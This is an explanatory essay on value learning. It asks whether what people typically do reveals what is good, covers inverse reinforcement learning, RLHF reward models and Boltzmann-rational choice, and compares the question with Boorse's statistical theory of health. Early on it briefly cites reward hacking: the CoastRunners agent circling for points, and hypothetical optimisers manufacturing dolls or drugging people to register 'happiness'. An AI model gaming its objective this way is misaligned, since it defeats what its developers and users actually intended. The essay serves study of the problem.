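# Can value learning infer what is good from what is typical in behaviour?

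## What would it mean to learn what is good from what people usually do?

In value learning, an AI system works out its aims from evidence about people instead of receiving them from a programmer. The evidence may be what people do, what they pick when offered two options, or what they say and write. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, which are stretches of behaviour that the system observes. They know of no proposal that addresses the whole problem, though researchers have studied many of its parts.

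The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would serve. Chatbot developers use a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developers train the model towards the kind they preferred. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, count this among the methods that represent what people value by their preferences alone.

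### Why not write the values down?

A written goal leaves things out, and a capable system may do very badly on whatever the goal omits. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls that researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went round in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and gestures, then build a more powerful system to maximise it. Soares points out that the easiest way to do that would be to manufacture enormous numbers of small mechanical dolls that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. If a programmer added a rule that only humans count, the easiest method would be to drug them.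 If drugs were forbidden, it would be to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each rule blocks one method without changing the goal. Soares quotes a general diagnosis by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when a goal depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those others.

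In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell concludes that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly for systems used outside the laboratory or a game like chess. He proposes that machines pursue human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

Soares compares values to the concept of a cat. Writing a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video is close to hopeless, but engineers can train a system to do it from labelled examples, and perhaps values can be learned the same way. The analogy is weaker when the evidence is behaviour, because nobody has labelled the behaviour as good or bad. For example, someone who stays up too late does not mark the evening as a mistake.

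Some developers do write values down. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains that the company generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because rules don't cover every situation. But Claude still needs facts about people to apply the document. For instance, it tells Claude to accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and Claude has to work out which kinds those are.

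How much a system must infer from behaviour depends on its purpose. Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes ambitious value learning from imitation, which can at best match what people do. Ambitious value learning aims at a numerical ranking of outcomes that captures what humans care about, so that a system pursuing it could do better for people than they do for themselves. Such a system would have to identify which of people's late nights, for example, were mistakes, while an imitator could copy them all.

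### Four things that "human values" can mean

People use the phrase "human values" for at least four things:

- what people typically do, meaning what is statistically common in some stated group (the word "typical" implies no approval);
- what people want, which is a fact about their psychology;
- what people endorse, meaning what they stand by when they think it over;
- what is good, whether or not anyone does it, wants it or approves of it.

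Suppose a teacher finishes an episode of a series at eleven on a Tuesday night, and when the next one begins, she watches it. Most people following the series do the same, so her behaviour is typical of that group.

She may watch the next episode without wanting to. Netflix starts it automatically after five seconds unless the viewer has turned that feature off, and she may have been half asleep and ready to stop. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the same gap between what people do and what they want, using the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies in a grocery shop. Perhaps he wants anchovies, or perhaps he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it.

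Suppose instead that she badly wants to watch the episode. She may still not endorse watching it. On Sunday she resolved to be in bed by eleven on school nights, and at seven tomorrow morning she will wish she had kept to it. *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) gave a name to this habit of going to bed later than intended when no outside circumstance prevents an earlier bedtime. The study surveyed 177 people online, excluding those with sleep disorders and those on night shifts. The average score was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and people with higher scores more often felt that they had slept too little (a correlation of 0.61). Because the data are self-reports from a single survey, they cannot establish that procrastination caused the lack of sleep, but they are good evidence that people commonly intend one thing and do another. *An Exploratory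 Study on Sleep Procrastination* found that people rate their enjoyment of sleep above average, so they don't stay up because they dislike it.

What she endorses can also differ from what is good for her. Say that her resolution rests on a belief that anything under eight hours will ruin her health, that she in fact does perfectly well on seven, and that the late episode is the one hour of the day she spends with her husband. She would then be better off breaking the resolution. A late bedtime need not even cost any sleep. In the sample behind *Bedtime procrastination during the second COVID-19 lockdown in Portugal*, about 79 percent of people delayed going to bed, yet about 89 percent reported sleeping the recommended number of hours, probably in part because many of them also got up later. (Most of them said they felt tired during the day all the same, so the late nights may have had some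 other cost.)

One could try to close this last gap by asking what she would endorse if she had all the facts. That would deal with her mistake about the eight hours, but what she would endorse could still differ from what is good. Drawing on David Hume, Gabriel notes that someone with full information and flawless reasoning about means to ends could still have any goal, including harming themselves or others.

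Gabriel makes finer distinctions than these four. He asks whether an AI system should follow a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those shown in behaviour), informed preferences, interests or values, and finds that each choice would produce a different system. Most of that discussion concerns one person and one machine. Typicality becomes relevant when the machine learns from many people at once.

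### A hundred people at eleven o'clock

At 11 p.m., 100 people each choose between watching another episode (A) and going to bed (B). 62 choose A and 38 choose B. A learner receives only these choices, with no diaries, interviews, or record of when anyone's alarm goes off. What may it conclude?

It may infer how common the choice is. If the 100 are a random sample of a larger population, the share of that population who would choose A in the same circumstances is probably between about 52 and 71 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). So A is typical there, though only by a modest margin. A system that forecasts streaming traffic needs little more information than this.

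Going further requires assumptions from the start. The figure of 62 fits at least two different populations. In one, 62 people firmly prefer A and 38 firmly prefer B. In the other, all 100 people are equally torn, and each picks A on about 62 nights out of 100. We can't tell these populations apart from a single night's choices, but a helpful system should treat them differently. It should leave people in the first population to their separate habits, whereas everyone in the second has the same difficulty deciding.

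Circumstances also affect the number. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 regular Netflix users in the United States who had never turned autoplay off. Half of them, chosen at random, turned it off for 10 to 17 days. Both groups watched more than they had before the study, probably because they knew they were being studied, but the increase was 21 minutes a day smaller in the group without autoplay, and that group's sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter relative to the other group's. Turning autoplay off probably didn't change anyone's taste in television. If it didn't, some of the choices of A in a population like this one partly reflect how the software was set up.

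The extra viewing may not have gone against the viewers' wishes. Before the experiment, 84 percent of the participants agreed that they watched a reasonable amount, and 95 percent felt in control of the time they spent. But about six in ten also said that they did not like having content play automatically, even though every one of them had the feature on. The sample is small and the period short, but the answers suggest that asking people what they want will not always resolve what their choices leave unclear.

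Edelman and colleagues object that choices reflect impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as values, and that a record of choices doesn't distinguish between them. When someone puts a career ahead of relationships, the record is the same whether the cause was ambition or pressure from others. Economists have tried to filter out choices that don't reflect values, such as those made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a view of what is good for people, and that this view doesn't come from the choices themselves. They propose giving AI systems a richer representation of values that includes reasons and social meaning, though they say this work is still mostly theoretical.

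### Why bring in medicine?

Philosophers of medicine have debated a similar problem since the 1970s, when Christopher Boorse proposed that a person is healthy when the parts of the body work as is statistically typical of the species. On this view, one can tell health from disease without judging what is good. If he is right, people can derive at least one standard that matters a great deal to them from facts about what is usual. His critics have asked who belongs in the comparison group, what to say about a disease that nearly everyone has, and whether being untypical gives anyone a reason to do anything about it. Each objection has a counterpart for a learner that pools the evenings of 100 people, and in medicine both sides have had decades to repair their positions. But Boorse's theory is about organs, which have no views on how they ought to work, while the people a value learner observes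 do have views about how they ought to act and can revise them. An objection that defeats Boorse may therefore fail against value learning, or the other way round, so each one needs testing in its new setting.

### Two questions to keep apart

Discussions of value learning often conflate whether behaviour determines what people want with whether what people want determines what is good. They do so because doubt about either is enough to block the inference from "62 chose A" to "A is better".

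Gabriel raises both doubts. On the first question, he argues that many different reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, so anyone who infers wants from choices may have to make controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Better evidence might at least reduce this difficulty. On the second, he argues that people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they already believe, a problem that complete knowledge of their minds would not by itself solve. He concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices".

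Endorsement belongs to the second question. Many people who doubt that unexamined wants determine what is good think that wants that survive reflection might, or might come close enough for practical purposes.

A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other. Some philosophers hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants. That settles the second question for them, but they still cannot tell from 62 choices what the 62 people wanted. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and proposes a better way of inferring them, but even if his method worked perfectly, it would answer only the first question. He ends with a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking does negligible harm. De Font-Reaulx leaves it to engineers and philosophers to work out together whether an AI system that has correctly inferred this person's wants should help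 with the smoking.

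## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into values?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same terms as ordinary reinforcement learning. A state is a situation a person can be in, and an action is something the person can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Besides the reward function, there is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the person's action in every state, or the probability of each action if they don't always choose the same one. The 100 people at eleven o'clock face a problem with one state (on the sofa, next episode about to start) and two actions. A fuller description would add states for the following morning.

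Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner is given the states, actions, transition probabilities and an observed policy. It assumes the policy is optimal and has to find a reward function that would make it so. Ng and Russell wanted to use this method to teach a machine a skill by letting it watch an expert, and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

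Ng and Russell first proved that a reward function fits the observed policy exactly when, in every state, no alternative action leads on average to next states of higher value than the observed action does. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted rewards that the expert can expect afterwards under the observed policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition in full. Each alternative action gives one linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so standard software can find rewards that satisfy them all. Many reward functions do, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that put the observed action as far as possible ahead of the next-best action and that are zero in most states. When they had only a sample of the expert's behaviour, they guessed a reward function, computed the best behaviour under it, compared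 that with the expert's, and adjusted the guess. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of this general kind.

### From 62 choices to a number

An optimal demonstrator who prefers A even slightly will pick A every time. If a single reward function has to cover all 100 people, a 62–38 split is consistent with optimal choice only when A and B are exactly equally good. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose noisily, with better options more likely:

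P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person picks the action with the higher reward. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability that the person picks the best action approaches 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning.

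For two options, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β[R(A) − R(B)])

With 62 people choosing A, 38 choosing B and β = 1, the reward difference R(A) − R(B) is ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The uncertainty in the sample carries over. If the true share of A is anywhere between 52 and 71 percent, the difference is anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.90. It also depends on β, which the 62 choices do not reveal:

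| People choosing A, out of 100 | R(A) − R(B) if β = 0.5 | if β = 1 | if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | −0.98 | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 99 | 9.19 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

β changes the size of the difference and never its sign. The same holds with more than two options. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, write out the general solution for a one-step choice: the inferred reward of an option is the logarithm of its frequency, divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every option. The constant makes no difference to any comparison. So in a one-step choice the commoner option is the better one by construction, for any positive β. The data determine which option is commoner and by how much, while the link from commoner to better comes from the model. No set of observed shares could count against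 that link either, because rewards exist that fit any shares exactly (as long as somebody chose each option).

The exponential formula only partly explains this result. Pitis derives it from two main requirements. Better actions must be more likely, and the relative probability of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, not on what other options are available. These requirements force the exponential form only when there are three or more options. With two, they allow any rule in which the probability of choosing A rises with its advantage over B. The figure of 0.49 therefore depends on the exponential formula, but nearly any such rule would rank A above B. A looser model in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that a person picks the preferred option with a probability above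 one half, and it still ranks the majority's choice first.

The second requirement fails when options resemble each other, as Pitis acknowledges. Suppose the 62 viewers divide evenly between a drama and a comedy, and the learner records these as separate actions. The shares are now 31, 31 and 38, and going to bed has the highest inferred reward, 0.20 above either programme, although nobody has behaved differently. Both the typical choice and the inferred reward therefore depend on how the programmer divides up the options.

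*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for using the exponential formula. If all you know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, the formula gives the most noncommittal guess about how they choose. The noise is also useful, because someone who always picks A reveals only that A is best, while occasional choices of B give some indication of how much worse B is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the learner can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can identify her favourite but not, in general, the strength of her other preferences. If she chooses by the exponential formula and her estimates of her own tastes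 improve fast enough, the learner can recover the rewards by counting how often she picks each option, with an average error that shrinks over time.

That result assumes β is known. Most current Bayesian methods leave the designer to set it, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its experiments trained the learner on simulated experts ranging from random to optimal, using correct and incorrect values of β for each. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it. A wrong β can change a decision even when the ranking is right. Suppose a system has to weigh the extra episode against another benefit worth 0.7 on the same scale. It would choose the other benefit at β = 1 and the episode at β = 0.5.

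### Why the commuter's reward is at the office

With more than one state, IRL does more than take logarithms of frequencies. If a commuter spends 40 minutes of a 45-minute journey in traffic, ranking her preferences by time spent would wrongly put traffic first. An IRL learner instead compares what she did with what she could have done, so it needs the transition probabilities as well as a record of the trip.

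Suppose she passes ten junctions and at each one can turn towards her office or away from it. On one hypothesis the reward is at the office, which makes a turn towards it worth 2 more than a turn away. With β = 1 she should then turn towards it about 88 percent of the time. On a rival hypothesis she drives for pleasure, so both turns are equally good and she should pick each half the time. If she turns towards the office at all ten junctions, the first hypothesis gives that sequence a probability of about 0.28 and the second about 0.001. A learner that began with even odds would now favour the office by roughly 290 to 1, and would infer that she puts up with the 40 minutes in traffic to get there. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this form of IRL in 2007, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it with each action the expert takes.

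Frequency still matters, but it now applies to decisions instead of situations. For problems with many states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same logarithm to infer an action's long-run value, instead of its immediate reward, from how often a person takes that action in a given state. The long-run value includes everything expected to follow from the action. The method therefore treats the commuter's usual turn at a junction as her best turn there. The learner then searches for rewards that would explain all her usual turns together, and a reward at the office is a simple explanation.

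A reward for reaching the office is also more useful to learn than a list of turns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which learns directly which action to take in each state. If the commuter's usual bridge is closed, a system that has learned where she is going and what she minds along the way can plan another route, whereas a clone has learned nothing about what to do. Ng and Russell made this argument in 2000, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

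### Matching the average taxi driver

Real journeys have too many possible routes for anyone to observe how often people take each one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore describes each route by its features, which in this study were 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its counts, and the algorithm learns the weights.

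Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward weights by matching averages. If drivers make three left turns on an average trip, the model's predicted trips must also average three, and likewise for every other feature. Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, the most evenly spread, because any other would add preferences that the averages don't require. That distribution makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the noisy-choice formula with β absorbed into the weights. Fitting the weights is simple in principle. If the model's drivers turn left more often than the real ones, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns, recomputes the route probabilities, and repeats until the averages agree.

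If the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of these features, then once the model's expected feature totals match theirs, it does exactly as well as they do by their own standard, whatever their true weights are. This guarantee is attractive because it holds even if the learned weights are wrong. But it only ensures that the model matches the demonstrators, and ambitious value learning aims to outperform them.

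Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on 7,403 others, giving it the start and end of each trip. On average, its predicted route overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8 percent of the distance, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the best rival IRL method.

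Those scores measure how well the model predicts drivers' routes. The researchers assumed that drivers were trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and proposed using the learned weights to recommend routes to other people. If a driver took longer routes to increase the fare, that habit would also affect the weights, and a model that reproduced it would score better.

Because the model uses the same 22 weights across the whole city, the choice it rates best at a junction can differ from what most drivers do there. If most drivers turn left at one junction, but the weights learned from the rest of the city favour going straight on, the model treats the left turn as a mistake, judged by what drivers do elsewhere. If all 25 drivers had an aversion to left turns at every junction, the model would learn that aversion as a penalty for turning left.

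The inferred values also depend on where the model puts the noise in people's choices. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model applies the noisy-choice formula to whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. A model that applies the formula separately at each junction gives the route that starts alone 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. If drivers actually divide equally between the three routes, two thirds of them take the shared road, and the junction-by-junction model infers, at β = 1, that this road is better than the alternative by ln 2, or about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues' model correctly infers that the routes are equally good.

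In this study the input included the destination, represented as a state in which costs stop. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the drivers' learned preferences and the first part of a taxi's route to infer its destination. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), many current IRL methods are still based on the maximum entropy principle, with neural networks in place of hand-picked features.

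### The same formula in chatbot training

To train a chatbot from people's comparisons of its answers, developers build a reward model, a network that scores each answer so as to predict which of two a rater will pick. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, explains that the standard reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of both. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, this becomes:

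P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options with β = 1. If 62 of 100 raters prefer answer 1, its reward is 0.49 higher, as with the late episode. Developers rarely have 100 ratings of the same pair, so the network pools comparisons of similar answers and gives high scores to the features that preferred answers tend to share.

Jeon and colleagues use the same formula to interpret many kinds of behaviour as choices, changing only the set of options and what they stand for. They treat a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have taken, and a rating as a choice between the two answers on the screen. Switching off a robot is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. A tidy row of shoes by the front door is also evidence, since somebody took the trouble to arrange them. Using one formula makes it easier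 to combine different kinds of evidence, but it also means that each kind relies on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better.

That assumption can fail in a known direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the famous Linda problem as an example. People are told that Linda is a bright graduate who cared about social justice as a student, and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. The paper's main experiments simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. If 100 such ratings all concerned the Linda question, the standard formula would score the biased answer higher than the correct one by ln 3, or about 1.1.

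They replace the single fixed β with one that varies between comparisons. A language model estimates the probability that each pick reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher that probability, the lower the β for that comparison. Suppose the 75 biased picks get β = 0.1 and the 25 sound ones get β = 0.9. The biased picks then have a total weight of 7.5 and the sound ones 22.5, so the minority's answer gets the higher reward. In the experiments, chatbots trained this way were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than chatbots trained without the adjustment. So a learner can avoid treating the more common choice as better, but here it relied on information from outside the ratings to do so. Probability theory identifies the mistake in the Linda problem, but there is no comparable theory for identifying mistakes about when to go to bed.

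### Learning named values

The reward functions so far each produce a single number that doesn't show which values lie behind it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want the learner to identify which values a person acts on and how much each one matters. They start with a list of value labels that people have already judged relevant, such as efficiency and sustainability for a car journey. For each label, the learner needs an alignment function, which scores how well a route serves that value. A person's value system is then a set of weights on those scores.

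In the paper's example, a short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the routes total −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower. Someone who saw only her choice might wrongly guess that she cares more about sustainability than efficiency.

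The learning has two stages, which use the two techniques described above. First, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and indicate how much better one is than the other. The learner fits the alignment functions to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer comparisons here because optimal behaviour reveals little about options that nobody takes. If an agent always picks the first of three options, the order of the other two stays unknown. Second, the learner applies maximum-entropy IRL to an individual's behaviour to find the weights. The meaning of sustainability therefore comes from the experts, and behaviour is used only to infer how much a given person cares about it.

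They tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, at whatever risk). In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner used the alignment functions from the first stage to predict which of two random courses of action an agent would prefer. It was right at least 98 percent of the time in Firefighters, for every set of weights tried, and every time in Roadworld.

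In Firefighters, the second stage learned every weight to within about 0.002 of the true one. In Roadworld, the learned drivers chose the same routes as the real ones, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. One simulated driver put no weight on sustainability, a third on comfort and two thirds on efficiency. The learner gave sustainability 0.15, comfort 0.41 and efficiency 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The learned weights still predicted 95 percent of that driver's preferences between random routes, the lowest figure for any of the ten drivers tested. In a city where the fast roads burned more fuel, a system with those weights might choose routes that the driver would not.

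The test conditions favoured the method because the agents were programs that had weights of the assumed kind, and in Firefighters they chose their actions with the same noisy procedure that the learner assumed. In the second stage the learner also worked from the agents' actual policies, whereas a real application would have only a sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society understands the values in roughly the same way, and that people act on their values first and use other motives only to break ties. Applied to the teacher on her sofa, the method would have to attribute her regular late nights to one of her values, even if she regrets every one. The group has tried a related method on real data about one-off decisions, but has not yet tested its approach on real sequences of behaviour.

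## How did Christopher Boorse define health by what is typical of a species?

An observer of the teacher's evenings must tell her mistakes from her choices. Pathologists similarly must tell a failing heart from one that merely pumps less than most. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, set out to explain the pathologists' distinction. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, starts from the medical axiom that health is the absence of disease. The axiom is empty if a disease is just anything inconsistent with health, so he defines disease by appeal to what is typical of the species. He later named this account the biostatistical theory (BST).

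Boorse uses "disease" as broadly as medical reference books do, to cover infections, broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning. He points out that if the word were used more narrowly, a person could be perfectly healthy and dead. He leaves mental health out of the 1977 argument because its vocabulary is too controversial to test a definition on.

### Why being common is not enough

Boorse rejects the simplest statistical theory of health, which says that a trait is healthy if most people have it. Red hair is rare but healthy, and tooth decay is a disease even though nearly everyone gets it.

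He also rejects the view, which he thought most writers on the subject held, that calling something a disease partly condemns it. Being short may spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Disease can't be defined as whatever doctors treat either, because doctors perform circumcisions and prescribe contraceptives without regarding foreskins or fertility as diseases. Pain also fails as a test, since teething and childbirth hurt but aren't diseases, and tuberculosis can be present without any symptoms.

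Yet Boorse thinks statistics are needed, because without some notion of the average heart or kidney we could not tell what a normal one is like. He applies statistics to how well parts of the body do their jobs, not to traits in general. Red hair makes no part work worse, so its rarity is irrelevant to health. Tooth decay is harder for him because nearly everyone has some, so he added wording about damage from the environment.

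### The four clauses

The 1977 definition runs, in close paraphrase:

1. The reference class is a natural group of organisms that share one functional design. In practice this means organisms of the same species, sex and age group.
2. A part's normal function is whatever it typically contributes, in members of that class, to their own survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy when every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, whenever the typical occasion arises, at least as efficiently as is typical.
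4. A disease is a type of internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse's reference class is narrower than the species. It takes account of age because a baby who cannot walk is healthy, while an adult who cannot walk is not. It also takes account of sex because female characteristics occur together as a single working design, as do male ones, and describing the typical human as having "either ovaries or testicles" would miss this. Boorse accepts an either-or description for traits that don't come in such bundles, so typical human blood is A, B, AB or O. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, questions whether these groups are the natural ones, pointing out that people with a given disease also form a class that occurs in nature.

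Boorse defines function in terms of goals. An organism is directed towards a goal if, when its surroundings change, it tends to adjust its behaviour in ways that bring about the same result. These goals form a hierarchy. For example, a spider's cells make compounds that help its muscles contract, which lets it spin a web, which helps it to stay alive and breed. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top of the hierarchy. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood and not to make heart sounds, although every beating heart does both. The contribution must also be typical. If a squirrel avoids being run over because its tail catches in a crack, protection from cars is still not a function of squirrels' tails.

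Boorse admits that biology leaves some choice of goals. The same behaviour usually serves the individual, its genes, its species and the balance of its ecosystem, and geneticists and ecologists may choose different goals from among these. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiologists seem to assume them in their textbooks, and physiology is the part of biology that bears on health. He argues that once someone has chosen the goals, what contributes to them is a matter of fact.

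This choice of goals produces some odd cases. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, describes a prairie dog whose warning call lowers its own chances of surviving and breeding. Nothing is wrong with the animal, because the call protects relatives that carry the same genes. Hausman therefore treats the transmission of genes as the highest goal, and survival and reproduction as very good approximations to it. In his view, natural selection imposes this goal without any human approval. He also allows smaller systems to have their own goals, so the blood vessels in a malignant tumour can work efficiently for the tumour while shortening the patient's life.

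Boorse calls the typical functions of a species, taken together, its species design. This is the composite portrait that a physiology textbook gives of "the frog" or "the shark". A naturalist arrives at it by averaging over a large sample, and perhaps no actual frog matches it, since every frog is unusual in some way and most have suffered some injury. The design is an ideal only in the sense that a chemist's ideal gas is, and a frog that departs from it is not at fault. Boorse thinks that species are very uniform over the timescales that matter to doctors, although evolution depends on variation. A doctor diagnosing pancreatitis, for example, has to be confident that the patient has a pancreas, near the stomach, that secretes particular enzymes.

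In the health clause, "ready to perform" means that a defect can be a disease even when it is not currently causing trouble. A haemophiliac whom others protect from every scratch still has a disease, because his blood would not clot if he were cut. "At least as efficiently" means that superior functioning is not a disease, so a long-distance runner's unusual heart is healthy. An overactive thyroid gland is still diseased, because its function is to secrete the amount of hormone the body needs, and too much serves that function as badly as too little.

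### One heart, step by step

Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, describes Mr Smith, a 70-year-old patient who has been short of breath for some weeks. Doctors measure how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. The average is about 60 percent. Mr Smith's ejection fraction settled at 50 percent after a heart attack a few years ago, and has now fallen to 20 percent.

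The comparison group is other men of about 70, because an ejection fraction that is normal at age 80 can be abnormal at age 20. Mr Smith's heart pumps blood, makes a noise, gives off heat and burns glucose, but its function is pumping, because that typically keeps men of his age alive. Schwartz notes that men of 70 have mostly finished having children, so the definition should probably read "survival or reproduction". One then compares how efficiently his heart pumps with how efficiently the other men's hearts do. His ejection fraction was once 50 percent, which is below average but within the usual range. It is now 20 percent, far below that range, so fluid is leaking into his lungs and he has a disease, congestive heart failure.

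He was not perfectly healthy at 50 percent either. The definition covers every internal part, and a heart attack kills some of the heart's muscle, so that tissue had already stopped doing its job even though the heart as a whole met the standard. Boorse (2024) defends this strict reading in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*. He counts even a single dead cell as trivial pathology and accepts that nobody is completely free of disease.

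### How far below typical is too far?

Half of all hearts pump less well than the median heart, and they are not all diseased. Boorse says a heart counts as diseased only if its efficiency falls more than a certain distance below the mean, and that people can only choose this distance by convention. He thinks the exact cutoff matters little in practice, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

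Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, argues against using the "normal range" on a laboratory report to define health. That range is usually the middle 95 percent of results from apparently healthy people, so about one healthy person in 20 falls outside it by definition. The 95 percent figure is arbitrary, and the substance measured may be only indirectly related to how well any organ works.

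Schwartz imagines a model of printer whose units leave the factory printing between 8 and 12 pages a minute. The manufacturer's specifications and advertising determine which of those speeds are acceptable, but a species has no manufacturer. Schwartz takes Boorse to draw the line by frequency instead, somewhere near two standard deviations below the mean. He argues that this method misses dysfunctions that are common. More than 17 percent of men over 70 have serious urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate, about 16 percent of people over 85 have dementia of the Alzheimer's type, and in some breeds of dog more than 30 percent have malformed hips. He also argues that the method classes some members of a group as dysfunctional even when all of them are healthy. If the ejection fractions of all 20-year-old men lay between 50 and 70 percent, the lowest one or two in every hundred would count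 as dysfunctional even though nothing was wrong with them.

In a simplified example of the first of these errors, some men in a group have an ejection fraction of 20 percent and the rest have 60 percent.

| Share of men at 20 percent | Mean | Two standard deviations below the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.6 | 51.6 | 60 |
| 30% | 48.0 | 11.3 | 60 |
| 60% | 36.0 | below zero | 20 |

When one man in a hundred has a failing heart, his 20 percent is well below the line of 51.6. If 30 in a hundred have hearts that pump no better than his, they lower the mean and widen the spread so much that the line drops to 11.3, and all 30 are above it.

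Schwartz proposes drawing the line between normal function and dysfunction by consequences as well as frequency. If a level of functioning has serious effects, the line moves up to include more people as dysfunctional, and if it has none, the line moves down. He imagines two areas of the brain that both lose cells with age. In men of 70, the lowest 30 percent for one area have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but for the other area only the lowest 2 percent do. Doctors would surely call 30 percent of the men dysfunctional in the first area and 2 percent in the second. To keep out personal preferences, such as a vain man's disappointment at his ejection fraction, Schwartz counts only effects that significantly reduce an ability that has long been standard in the species, such as seeing or speaking. He concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and that some arbitrariness will remain.

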